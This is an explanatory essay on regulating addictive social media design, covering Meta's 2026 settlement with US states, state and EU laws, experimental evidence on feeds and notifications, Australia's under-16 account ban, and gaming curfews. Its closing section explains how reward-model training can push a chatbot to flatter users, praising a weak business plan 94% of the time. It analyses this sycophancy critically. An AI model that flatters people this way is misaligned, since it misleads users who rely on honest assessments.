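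Suppose a nurse watches videos until three in the morning and makes a mistake on the next day's shift. Her manager may fairly blame her, since she knew she had to work and could have put the phone in another room. Whether the platform should keep sending notifications at two in the morning is a separate question, which depends on who can prevent the next mistake and what they would have to give up to do so. The company may have a duty to change the product even if it did nothing blameworthy before it saw the problem in its own data.

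Chater and Loewenstein cite research showing that people tend to treat responsibility as a fixed quantity, so that giving more to one party leaves less for another. But holding one party more responsible doesn't make the other less so, even though courts have to divide a sum of damages between them. If a driver speeds through a junction where the council has left the lights broken for a month, neither one's fault excuses the other.

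In future, it makes sense for each party to do what it can do best. A company can turn off night-time notifications for ten million people in an afternoon, while each of those people would have to find the setting. Only the nurse knows whether a late session was a waste of sleep or a long talk with a friend in trouble. The company should therefore give her limits that work and stop designing the app to undermine them, and she should decide when to use them. If she ignores them, that is mostly her own affair. That is harder to say of a first-year student whose classmates arrange everything on Instagram, because her phone settings can't change where they make plans.

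## What do design rules change?

A design rule can make Meta change Instagram for all of a student's classmates at once, even though she can't get them to leave it herself. An unusually detailed American example limits teenagers' time on Facebook and Instagram, but it doesn't change infinite scroll and it leaves the personalised feed switched on. Experiments suggest that some of the disputed features keep people watching, but there is much less evidence that teenagers feel better without them.

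### What Meta agreed to

On 26 August 2026 a federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, approved Meta's settlement with the states as a consent judgment, an agreement that a court can enforce. The judgment took effect the next day and covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta admits no wrongdoing. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that Texas made a separate deal worth more than $1 billion. This helps explain why some reports put the total at $17 billion and others at $18 billion.

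The terms treat each feature differently. The table follows PPC Land's account of the full text, which applies to users aged 13 to 17.

| Feature | What the judgment requires | Who can loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram combined | A supervising parent |
| Night use | Blocked from midnight to 6 a.m. | A supervising parent |
| Like counts | Hidden on the teenager's own posts and other people's | A supervising parent |
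| Autoplay | An option to turn it off | The teenager, unless a parent has turned it off |
| Personalised feed | An option to replace it with a chronological one | The teenager, unless a parent has replaced it |
| Filters that imitate cosmetic surgery | Disabled | Nobody |
| Infinite scroll | Nothing | Not applicable |

Other accounts of the settlement are less clear about some of these features. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026) mentions hidden like counts only on teenagers' own posts. Meta only has to offer an off switch for autoplay that a teenager can reach in three taps or swipes, though the headline's promise of design changes might suggest that autoplay is gone. In *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Jennifer King of Stanford University says that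 the settlement does not address infinite scroll, and PPC Land's reading supports this.

The two-hour limit exempts messaging and videos of 22 minutes or longer. A 14-year-old who has used up the two hours by 9 p.m. can therefore watch 25-minute videos until midnight, and can still message friends at 2 a.m. Meta must not suggest either activity when the time runs out. It must also silence notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., except for urgent security notices.

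There are good reasons for both exemptions. A teenager in distress can still message a friend at night, and a long video eventually ends. But blackmailers also use messaging to reach victims, so the judgment separately requires Meta to tell supervising parents when their child first exchanges messages with an adult.

Meta must also interrupt long sessions. Teenagers will see a notice after 15 minutes of continuous use, a pause after 60 minutes of use in a day, and another pause after 90. Each interruption will be longer or more prominent than the last. During school hours, Meta must mute all notifications except messages and security notices.

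These changes are arriving in stages. On 2 December, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* that the first would come that month. Two days later, Bell (2026) reported in *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out* that the chronological feed was available. Teenagers who choose it can still visit the personalised feed. The pauses are due by late December and the other main product changes by late February 2027.

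### A default that most teenagers can't change

Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, complains that the settlement relies too much on parents to police their children. This is a fair criticism of the terms on autoplay and the feed, which change nothing until a teenager or parent acts. Meta must at least offer new teenage users the chronological feed within ten days, and repeat the offer every 90 days unless they turn the reminders off. It may not preselect either answer.

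The time limits, by contrast, apply when parents do nothing, and only a parent who has set up supervision can relax them. If as few parents set up supervision on Instagram as on Snapchat, the two-hour "default" will be a fixed rule for most teenagers. It will protect teenagers with uninvolved parents, but it will also stop them from getting an extra half-hour when the school drama club is planning a show on Instagram.

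When a parent relaxes a limit, Meta must first ask whether the change should last for today only, a week, 30 days or until someone changes it back. Without this question, a parent who gives in during one argument might remove the limit for years.

The cap will also miss many heavy users of social media, because it counts only time on Meta's apps. A teenager who spends three hours a day on social media, split equally between Instagram, TikTok and Snapchat, will get one pause on Instagram and never reach the two-hour limit. The night block will probably affect more people, since it applies however little they used the app that day.

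### Telling teenagers from adults

These protections don't reach teenagers whom Meta mistakes for adults. By August 2027 Meta must use some form of age assurance on every user in the participating states, and the judgment limits how often it may make that mistake. With a commercially available method, Meta may misclassify at most 3% of users aged 13 to 15 and 10% of those aged 16 and 17. If it builds its own method, the limits are 7% and 14% after one year, falling to 5% and 10% after two.

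Repeated attempts could raise that number. Suppose each attempt had an independent 10% chance of classifying a 16-year-old as an adult. The chance of at least one success would be 27% in three attempts (1 − 0.9³) and 47% in six. Real errors are less independent, because a 16-year-old who looks 25 will look that old every time, but a teenager could still gain by trying again. The judgment therefore limits users to three attempts by any one method in a day and six in two years, and counts attempts from all the accounts that Meta can link to the same person.

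These error limits apply only to teenagers mistaken for adults, so Meta could meet them by setting its cut-off high and treating many 19-year-olds as 17. New users whose age Meta has not assessed after 14 days also get the teenage settings, whatever age they gave. A rule for minors will therefore restrict some adults, at least until they prove their age. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, they won't have to provide government identification.

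### Why the limits depend on Meta's rivals

The limits will tighten if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all adopt equivalent ones. The night block would be longer, and each Meta app would have a 60-minute limit within the existing two-hour total. The California Attorney General's summary describes this as a cut to one hour, but a teenager could still spend an hour on Instagram and an hour on Facebook during the day. The time limits would also last ten years instead of five.

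According to Bansal and Hendrix, a rival can qualify by settling with the states, coming under a law that imposes the same duties, or adopting those duties voluntarily and having someone verify that it complies. Every rival would also need age assurance at least as strict as Meta's and five years of independent audits. Meta's public appeal names only TikTok and YouTube, but the stricter phase can't begin without Snap.

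Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) argues that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". Evidence from adults supports this, since those whom researchers paid to leave Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps. The argument also serves Meta's interests, because the company would lose viewers to its rivals if it alone had to close at midnight.

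Under the settlement, the states can collect about $5 billion more from Meta if its competitors accept the time limits and the most profitable of them pay comparable sums, which encourages the states to keep suing. But if a state settles with TikTok on gentler terms, it must loosen Meta's terms to match. A state that rushes to settle with TikTok could therefore weaken the protections that teenagers already have on Instagram.

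A new app also becomes one of the rivals that must take part once it has at least five million American teenage users who spend an average of 30 minutes a day on it, for four months running. The definition excludes AI chatbots, so teenagers could move their time from Instagram to a popular chatbot without affecting the scheme.

### Who checks, and what they check

An independent auditor paid by Meta will have access to its staff, internal documents and data. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it that the auditor approves. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that parents are unlikely to see the underlying data, because the states must keep the reports confidential. PPC Land notes that the auditor must publish a summary of each final report, though the first is more than a year away.

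Arturo Béjar, a former Meta child safety leader who testified against the company at the trial, raises a more serious problem. He wants companies to have a duty to reduce harm, with someone independent measuring whether they succeed. Under the judgment, the auditor instead checks whether Meta has made the required changes. Meta must report how the pauses affect teenagers who use its apps for an hour or more a day, but it doesn't have to reduce their use by any set amount. Even if the pauses fail, Meta can comply by studying them, considering changes and recording why it made none. TikTok's one-hour prompt barely reduced teenagers' use, but it might have passed such a test.

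A company could meet a numerical target for total hours by making the app worse for everyone or by driving away teenagers who used it moderately. It would be easier to require Meta to publish how many teenagers use its apps late at night and how many exceed two hours. Outsiders could then see whether the limits work.

### What other governments require

California and New York put more weight on the feed. The comparison below includes their laws and the European Union's Digital Services Act.

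| Rule | Whom it protects | Personalised feed | Night-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta judgment | Ages 13 to 17 | On unless someone turns it off | Apps blocked, notifications muted |
| California's SB 976 | Under 18 | Off unless a parent agrees | Notifications muted unless a parent agrees |
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | Under 18 | Off unless a parent agrees | Notifications muted unless a parent agrees |
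| Digital Services Act | All users | Largest platforms must offer an alternative | No fixed rule |

California passed SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, in 2024. It defines an "addictive feed" broadly, as one that selects or ranks posts using information about the user or the user's device. A child can still search for videos or see posts from accounts they have chosen. The law at first covered only users a platform knew were minors, and platforms are due to start working out users' ages in January 2027. Courts have blocked parts of the law, including its rule on notifications.

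New York's law, also from 2024, treats feeds much the same way. It leaves the details to the state's attorney general, Letitia James, who proposed rules in September 2025, and it takes effect 180 days after those rules are final. The law would not close any app at night, so a teenager in New York could lose the personalised feed under state law and access after midnight under the Meta judgment.

In August 2026, a court in New Mexico, which had sued Meta separately, limited accounts belonging to under-18s to 90 hours a month. That averages three hours a day, but a teenager could spend six hours on a Saturday and less on other days. A monthly limit suits someone whose use varies, but it does less to protect sleep than a block at midnight.

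The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their services create. It doesn't list forbidden features, and the European Commission judges whether the platforms have done enough. The Commission can therefore act on behalf of adults, and against features that didn't exist when the law passed. But companies don't know in advance exactly what the law requires, and cases take years. If the Commission confirms its preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta, it can fine each company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

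The Act has already led to the removal of one product. In 2024 TikTok launched a rewards programme in France and Spain that gave users points for watching videos and let them exchange the points for vouchers. The Commission opened a case over the programme's addictive potential, and within four months TikTok had made a binding promise to withdraw it from the EU. This was an easy case because TikTok could drop the rewards without changing its main feed.

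A company can also undermine the option that the Act's rule on feeds requires. Meta offered European users a feed without profiling, but returned them to the profiled one when they reopened the app. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued, and in October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to respect the user's choice. American regulators will need to watch for the same problem.

The Commission has also planned a Digital Fairness Act, which would bring addictive design under consumer law and could cover games, online shops and smaller services. The Commission scheduled its proposal for late 2026. The European Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text, so companies would not face new duties for some time.

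### Charging for compulsive use

Economists suggest that, instead of specifying features one by one, a government could charge a company for harmful use and let it find the cheapest way to reduce that use. Suppose a platform earns 30 cents from each hour a user watches. If it must pay 40 cents for every hour a teenager watches after midnight, it loses 10 cents on each of those hours and has a reason to end them, perhaps by muting notifications or slowing the feed. A charge of 10 cents on every hour would also raise money, but the platform would still gain 20 cents from each hour the teenager watches after midnight.

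Companies cannot directly observe which hours of use are compulsive, so the charge would have to be based on a proxy, such as late-night use or time beyond a limit the user has set. Both are imperfect. A nurse coming off a late shift may choose to watch videos at two in the morning, and a company charged when users exceed their limits would have an incentive to discourage them from setting any.

Most of the better-known proposals tax something easier to measure. In 2019 the economist Paul Romer suggested a progressive tax on revenue from targeted advertising. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson have since proposed a 50% tax on digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year. These taxes would make advertising less profitable and might push companies towards subscriptions, but they don't distinguish between hours that users regret and hours they enjoy. Meta's payments to the states give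 it even less reason to change, because the amount doesn't depend on how long teenagers spend on its apps.

### Do the features matter?

The largest test of a feed took place before any of these laws. In late 2020, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues studied more than 20,000 adult users on each of two platforms, Facebook and Instagram, and randomly gave some of them a chronological feed for three months (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, 2023). Facebook users who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time there than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological feed therefore cut time on Facebook by about a fifth (1.37 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 0.79). It cut time on Instagram by about a tenth.

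Instagram users with chronological feeds moved some of their time on the app to TikTok and YouTube. People with chronological feeds also saw more posts from untrustworthy sources, although those on Facebook saw less uncivil language. Their political attitudes hardly changed. The experiment supports the claim that ranking keeps people on a platform, but a chronological feed isn't better in every way. All the participants were adults, so the experiment is weak evidence about teenagers.

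Turning a ranked feed off may not undo its effects either. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Turning the ranked feed on increased engagement and moved some political opinions to the right, but turning it off didn't move them back. One reason is that people had followed new accounts while the ranked feed was on, and those accounts stayed in the chronological feed. The effects may also persist for a teenager who switches Instagram to a chronological feed after three years of recommendations.

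The evidence on other features is thinner. Schaffner and colleagues had 76 Netflix users turn off autoplay, and found that they watched less each day and in shorter sessions. This suggests that autoplay increases viewing, though the result may not apply to 20-second videos, which are very different from 45-minute episodes. The timing of notifications seems to matter too. In a two-week experiment in India, Fitz and colleagues found that people who received their notifications in three daily batches were in a better mood and felt more in control of their phones. People who received none felt more anxious and worried more about missing out. Muting a phone at night and during lessons is closer to batching than to blocking all notifications, so these findings are encouraging for that approach.

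Meta tested hiding like counts on Instagram under the name Project Daisy. Teenagers had told its researchers that the counts made them anxious, but staff saw no change in overall measures of wellbeing, according to internal slides that the *Wall Street Journal* published in 2021. Hiding the counts may still help the few people who care most about likes, since their improvement might not show up in an average.

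These effects on time are smaller than the effect of the six-second wait in the Danish trial, even allowing for the Danish teenagers being volunteers. This suggests that regulators may have paid too much attention to what happens after a session begins. The Meta judgment slows the opening of the app only if the teenager has run out of time or it is after midnight.

The judgment changes many features for millions of teenagers, so it could provide better evidence than any of these experiments. Florida has not joined, so researchers could compare its teenagers with those in neighbouring Georgia before and after the limits begin. They would have to allow for Florida's own law on children's accounts. Separating the effects of the night block and the daily limit would be harder, because both are due at about the same time. If Meta introduced them a few months apart in randomly chosen states, it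 could find out which one improves sleep.

### Can a law regulate design without regulating speech?

American companies argue that these features can't be separated from what people publish. An endless feed of parking notices would hold nobody's attention, so they say a legislator who objects to endless scrolling must really object to the posts. They also compare choosing and ordering posts to an editor's choice of stories for a front page. Forbidding a platform to recommend a video to a 16-year-old makes it harder for the video's maker to find an audience and for the 16-year-old to see lawful speech.

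The US Supreme Court accepted part of this argument in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the 2024 case in which Justice Barrett questioned the protection of some algorithms. The majority held that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards. It did not decide whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to what users do. TikTok's feed looks rather like this, since its scoring equation predicts likes and viewing time without considering what a video says. But real feeds also demote material that breaks the company's rules, so most of them combine users' behavior with the platform's own standards.

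But a rule can affect speech without depending on what anyone says. In 1989 the Supreme Court upheld New York City's control of the volume at concerts in Central Park, although volume is part of a rock band's performance. The rule applied whatever the band played. A midnight block also treats homework videos and gossip the same way. Such neutral rules face a less strict test than rules about content, but they must still serve an important purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary.

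Lower courts have reached different results for different features. In September 2024 a federal judge blocked a Utah law that turned off autoplay, infinite scroll and notifications for minors, reasoning that it singled out social speech and left the same features alone on other sites. That December another judge let most of California's SB 976 proceed but blocked its limits on notifications, partly because other apps could still interrupt children at the same hours. A law that also covered Netflix and sports apps would look more neutral, but it would restrict many products that nobody has shown to be harmful.

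In 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block SB 976's rule on feeds as a whole, because whether a feed expresses a company's views depends on how that feed works. It did block the rule that hid like counts by default, because it found that California could have pursued its aim in less restrictive ways. In August 2026 a federal judge in California rejected a challenge by Meta and TikTok, ruling that minors' algorithmic feeds are not protected speech, according to PPC Land. That ruling helps states that want to regulate feeds, but higher courts may disagree.

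The Meta judgment does not settle whether states can impose design rules, because a company may accept restrictions that a legislature could not impose on it. Meta will now hide like counts from teenagers in California, although the appeals court had stopped the state from requiring this by statute. A rival that refuses to settle could still challenge the same rule in court. Meta also denies liability in the agreement, which disclaims any effect as a precedent in states that haven't joined. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, therefore goes too far when she argues that Meta, by asking the court to approve the changes, has admitted that law enforcers can regulate its design.

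The objection to laws that give users a choice is weaker, because users, not the government, decide what their feeds contain. An off switch for the personalised feed would therefore be one of the easier rules to defend, including for adults. Europeans already have this switch on the largest platforms, but Bell reports that in the United States Instagram offers its new opt-out only to teenagers.

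## What have bans achieved?

Three months after Australia barred under-16s from holding social media accounts, most children who had an account before the ban still had one. Their sleep and wellbeing had not measurably changed, but so few had left social media that this is poor evidence about whether leaving helps. Governments that had earlier limited children's gaming also struggled to show that the limits worked.

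### What the Australian law requires

Australia's law took effect on 10 December 2025. It requires platforms to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from having accounts, and it sets no penalty for children or parents who get around it. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, considers that it covers Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Messaging services such as WhatsApp are exempt. The law restricts only accounts, so a 14-year-old may still watch YouTube without signing in.

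Platforms must do more than accept the age a user gives. They can start with information they already have, such as how long an account has existed or whether friends wished its owner a happy 14th birthday. If that leaves doubt, they can ask for an identity document or a selfie, which software uses to estimate the user's age. They must offer an alternative to government identification.

Age estimates from selfies are least useful close to the age limit. Suppose the software's estimates follow a bell curve around a person's true age, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. If the platform admits anyone with an estimated age of 16 or more, it will wrongly admit about 2% of children who have just turned 13 and 25% of those who have just turned 15. To admit only 5% of the 15-year-olds, it would have to require an estimated age of about 17.5, and would then turn away 84% of people who have just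 turned 16. Those 16-year-olds would have to prove their age another way, probably with a document. Stricter enforcement therefore requires more people who are old enough for an account to hand over sensitive data.

### The first three months

Before the ban began, eSafety recruited 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 and one parent of each, and it plans to follow them for two years. *Early days, early insights* (eSafety Commissioner, 2026) reports the first results, which come from 803 children aged 10 to 15 who answered questions in November or December 2025 and again in March or April 2026.

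| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before the ban | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Thought most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Thought children without social media are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |

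About 37% of the children had an account both before and after the ban, which is seven in ten of those who started with one. Another 13% no longer had an account, but most of them still used a restricted platform without one. Only 3% went from having an account to not using these platforms at all. About three in five children said they used social media at least once a day, the same as before.

Most children who kept an account needed little or no trickery to do so. Half said a platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or older, and 18% said an age check had got their age wrong. Only 12% mentioned tricks such as make-up or someone else's identity document, 11% had help from a parent, and 7% used a VPN, which can make a phone appear to be in another country. More children would probably use these methods if platforms checked ages more thoroughly.

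eSafety enforces the ban as well as evaluating it, so it has some interest in blaming the platforms, although outside academics reviewed the report. An independent study led by the University of Newcastle in Australia also found widespread use. It followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17, and more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms three months into the ban, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). About two-thirds of the participants had met an age check, but often it only asked them to state their age. In a commercial survey reported in AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026), 31% of children had ever had their face scanned for age, and nearly half of those said they had passed as over 16.

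The Newcastle study also provides weak evidence that the ban had some effect. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose among those over 16, whom the ban doesn't cover. If use would otherwise have risen in both groups, the ban slightly limited it in the younger group. But the study had so few participants that the difference could easily be due to chance.

eSafety's survey has no such comparison group, since the ban covers the whole country. The children were also a few months older at the second survey, when more of them would normally have had accounts, so the ban may have reduced ownership by more than ten points. The season changed too. Children reported doing more homework after the ban, but eSafety points out that the first survey ran into the summer holidays.

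The children's wellbeing, self-esteem and sleep stayed the same on average, but these averages would not show even a large benefit from quitting. If 3% of children quit and each one's wellbeing improved by 0.2 standard deviations, the average would rise by only 0.006 standard deviations. The second survey therefore gives little support to either side of the argument about teenage mental health.

Later surveys should be more informative if platforms start removing more children. The eSafety Commissioner's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026) describes plans to record some participants' phone use automatically and, with consent, to link answers to school test results and medical records.

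### Where did 4.7 million accounts go?

In January 2026 the Australian government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That figure seems hard to reconcile with the survey, because Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, and many of them still had accounts in March.

The two figures count different things. Adding up the survey's results for each platform gives about 136 recently used accounts per 100 children before the ban and 110 after it. Across two million children, that is a fall from roughly 2.7 million accounts to 2.2 million, or about 500,000. The platforms removed about nine times that many accounts.

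Many of the removed accounts were probably dormant, since the survey counted only platforms a child had used in the past four weeks. It also counted at most one account per child on each platform, so it missed spare accounts. Other removed accounts may have belonged to children under 10 or to adults whom a platform mistook for children. Some children opened new accounts, including 8.5% of those who still had an account in March or April.

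Both figures can therefore be right, but the number of removed accounts is a poor measure of how many children have left. The same caution applies to the figure of 1.5 million teenage accounts in iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*.

### Will the platforms try harder?

In March 2026 eSafety announced that it was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. A platform that systematically breaks the law could be fined up to A$49.5 million (Xinhua, *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented*, 2026). That is about US$35 million, or Meta's average revenue for an hour and a half in 2025, so one such fine is unlikely to persuade Meta to turn away a generation of future users.

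The government responded with a bill to double the maximum fine and let the commissioner demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines*). Such documents could show whether a company tried and failed to find children or chose not to look. Reports conflict on whether the higher fine applies yet. InternetUA's *Австралія готує судові позови проти Facebook, TikTok та YouTube* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg story, puts the new maximum at A$109.2 million, but ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) still gave the old maximum two weeks later. Higher penalties normally apply only to later conduct, so the platforms' failures in the first months would probably fall under the lower limit.

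*Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the communications minister, Anika Wells, said in October that the commissioner was using "those powers to prepare her case" against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube. A court will decide whether the companies took "reasonable steps". They can argue that age estimates are unreliable near 16, but this is a weak excuse for never asking a child's age.

The ban also faces a legal challenge. In early November the High Court heard cases from Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group. Both argue that the ban interferes with political communication, which Australia's constitution implicitly protects. Reddit's lawyer called the ban a "profound restriction on political debate", according to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026). Wells replied that the government was defending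 children's right to be free from harm. If the challengers win, the ban could end before anyone learns what it would do if well enforced.

### Older limits on games and phones

In November 2011, South Korea began blocking under-16s from online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. Using national surveys of adolescents, Choi and colleagues (2018) found that internet use fell slightly in the first year but soon rose again, and concluded that the effect was too small to matter in practice. The curfew left out most mobile games just as teenagers were getting smartphones, and children could evade it by signing in with a parent's identity number. In 2021 the government decided to abolish the curfew, but families can still ask game companies to block play during hours they choose.

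In November 2019 China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days and barred them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined more than 7 billion hours of play on Chinese accounts before and after the change. They defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days a week. An account was 14% more likely to be used for heavy play in a given week after the limits began than before.

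This result is weaker evidence against the limits than it seems, because the records didn't include players' ages. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time on its Chinese games in September 2020. If minors accounted for a similar share of heavy play, halving their heavy play would have reduced the total by only about 3%, and a small increase among adults would have hidden the change.

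The study also predates a much stricter rule from 2021, which lets minors play only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays, for an hour a day. Tencent reported that minors' share of playing time then fell to 0.7%. But a child who uses a grandparent's account counts as an adult, so the figure has the same weakness as Australia's total of removed accounts.

School phone bans are easier to enforce because a teacher can see a phone, and the newer studies suggest that they help learning a little. In a randomised trial with nearly 17,000 college students in India, Sungu, Choudhury and Bjerre-Nielsen (2025) found that collecting phones before class raised grades by 0.086 standard deviations. Figlio and Özek (2025) studied a school district in Florida, where suspensions rose in the ban's first year and test scores improved slightly in the second. However, Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared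 1,227 pupils at 30 English secondary schools and found that wellbeing was no better where phone rules were strict. Pupils at the strict schools used their phones less during school hours but about as much overall. That comparison wasn't randomised, so the schools may have differed in other ways.

### Could a ban make it easier to stay away?

Many students in the collective-trap experiment wanted everyone to leave together, and a ban could achieve this without any teenager having to go first. Parents would benefit too, because they could refuse their child an account without making them the only one in the class who doesn't have one. One parent told eSafety that the law "has made saying no so much easier".

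The survey gives this argument some support. Fewer children thought those without social media were missing out, and the share of parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allow fell from 22.6% to 17.3%. The pressure eased mainly among parents of children aged 10 to 12, many of whom had not yet decided about a first account. But parents were just as worried as before that their own child would be left out. eSafety suspects that publicity explains much of the change in attitudes, because so few children had lost access.

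Supporters can reasonably ask for more time. A 15-year-old who loses an account also loses an established way of keeping in touch with friends, but a child who was nine when the ban began may never build a social life around Instagram. The clearest evidence of whether a ban works may therefore come from children who turn 13 several years after it started.

The Australian government compares its social media ban to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*. Many teenagers drink anyway, but a law that people often break can still prevent harm. Carpenter and Dobkin (2009) found that the death rate of young Americans rises by about 9% when they turn 21 and can legally buy alcohol. However, the social media ban could be harder to enforce, because a shop can check a customer's age at every purchase, while a child who passes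 a platform's check once may keep the account for years.

A poorly enforced ban can also make the pressure worse for children who obey it. If most of their friends stay on social media, they are in the same position as a student who quits alone. A 13- to 15-year-old told eSafety, "It's unfair just because I follow the rules I miss out." The argument that a ban breaks the trap therefore depends on removing most of a friendship group, and Australia hadn't come close to that by April.

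### What children can lose

Before the ban, 44% of the children expected it to affect them badly. Three months in, 20% said it had, 12% reported a good effect and 65% noticed no effect. Those who were worse off mostly found it harder to keep in touch with people or missed the entertainment, while those who benefited mentioned spending more time with their families or feeling safer. These shares would probably change if more children lost access, but it is not yet clear which group would grow faster.

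Averages are again a poor guide to the children who might lose most from a ban, such as isolated LGBTQ+ teenagers or children whose relatives live overseas. Only 11 of the 803 children were trans or gender-diverse, too few for a separate analysis. eSafety expects its larger surveys to allow comparisons for LGBTQ+ children, disabled children and those in remote areas.

Messaging can replace some of what children lose under a ban. The share who used it daily rose by 12 percentage points, and one parent described a daughter who swapped phone numbers with her friends and set up a WhatsApp group before the ban. A private group chat with friends is very different from an endless feed of strangers' videos. Children also played online games slightly more often, and more of them used Pinterest, which eSafety had not listed as restricted. Their use of AI chatbots didn't measurably change. Some of these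 shifts may have happened even without the ban.

Children who stay on social media may be less safe than before. Platforms give teenagers extra protection, such as limits on messages from adult strangers, and a 13-year-old who claims to be 30 loses it. One who claims to be 16 keeps many of these protections, because they apply until 18. Strangers can't send private messages to a child who watches without an account, but parents can't use the supervision tools that require one. The three-month survey covered problematic use but not sexual approaches or bullying, so it can't show whether those harms increased or decreased.

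Among parents whose child had recently used social media, the share who didn't know about it also rose, from 23% to 33%. The children may be hiding it, or the parents may assume that the ban has worked. Publicity just before the ban may also have made parents unusually attentive at the time. A child who is being blackmailed may find it harder to ask for help if that means admitting to a forbidden account. Schools and parents can reduce this risk by telling children that the law doesn't punish them.

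Renee Jones, whose son was at first a plaintiff in the High Court case, told reporters that the ban would leave young people ignorant of how to deal with others safely online. A 16-year-old who opens a first account sees the same feed as before the ban, but has less practice using it. But most people handle a persuasive product better at 16 than at 11, and schools can teach children to recognise a scam without giving them an Instagram account.

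Australia is still pressing companies to fix their products, despite critics' fear that a ban relieves that pressure because children are officially no longer on the platforms. On 25 November 2026 its parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires online services, including games and AI chatbots, to reduce foreseeable harm. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, calls the law a "blank check for political censorship" and promises to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law*). Fines under the Act can reach 5% of a company's global earnings, according to the Indian newspaper Punjabi Jagran (2026), so platforms now face far larger penalties for unsafe products than for letting children have accounts.

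### Which countries have followed?

Indonesia has restricted the widest range of services. In March 2026 it began restricting under-16s' accounts on those it considers high-risk, including the main social networks and the game platform Roblox.

European governments have mostly been slower. Danish parties agreed in November 2025 on a minimum age of 15, though parents could allow an account from 13. France's National Assembly voted in January 2026 to bar under-15s, and Spain's prime minister announced a plan in February to bar under-16s. By June, Xinhua listed Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye among the countries advancing such laws, but their bans were not yet in force.

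In the United States, Florida prohibits accounts for children under 14 on some platforms and requires a parent's consent for 14- and 15-year-olds. In November 2025, a federal appeals court allowed the state to enforce this law while the companies' challenge continued.

eSafety expects to publish its final report in early 2028, long after governments that legislate now will have passed their laws. But if their bans start at different times, researchers will be able to compare countries, much as they compared American colleges that gained Facebook in different years.

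## Do AI chatbots hold attention the way social media does?

Chatbots can hold people's attention by writing replies that people like, whereas a social media feed selects posts that keep them watching. Companion apps resemble social media most closely, and some send pleading messages when users try to leave. Companies that make general assistants have had less reason to prolong conversations, though advertising has begun to change that.

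### From choosing posts to writing replies

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how training shapes ChatGPT's replies. Developers start with a model that can predict text and train it on examples of good answers. They then have it answer many prompts, rate the answers, and adjust the model to make higher-rated answers more likely. The rating combines several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

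People can't rate every answer by hand, so developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their judgements. Raters or users see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices, the reward model learns to score any answer. The wider the gap between two scores, the more likely people are to prefer the higher-scoring answer. Developers then adjust the chatbot to make this quantity as large as possible:

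E[r(x, y)] − k × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is the chatbot's reply and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that reply. E is the average over many prompts and replies. π is the probability that the chatbot in training assigns to each possible reply, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before this stage. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and k sets the size of the penalty for that difference. Without a penalty, the chatbot could learn to produce strange text that happens to score well.

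The formula rewards whatever people approve of, whether or not it is good for them, so training can turn a mild preference among raters into almost constant flattery. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan, which the chatbot can either praise or criticise. Before this stage of training, it praises such plans 20% of the time. Raters prefer the praise in 60% of comparisons, so the usual method scores praise about 0.4 higher (the natural logarithm of 60 ÷ 40). If k is 0.1, training that fully maximises the formula multiplies the odds of praise by almost 60, and the chatbot then praises the plan 94% of the time.

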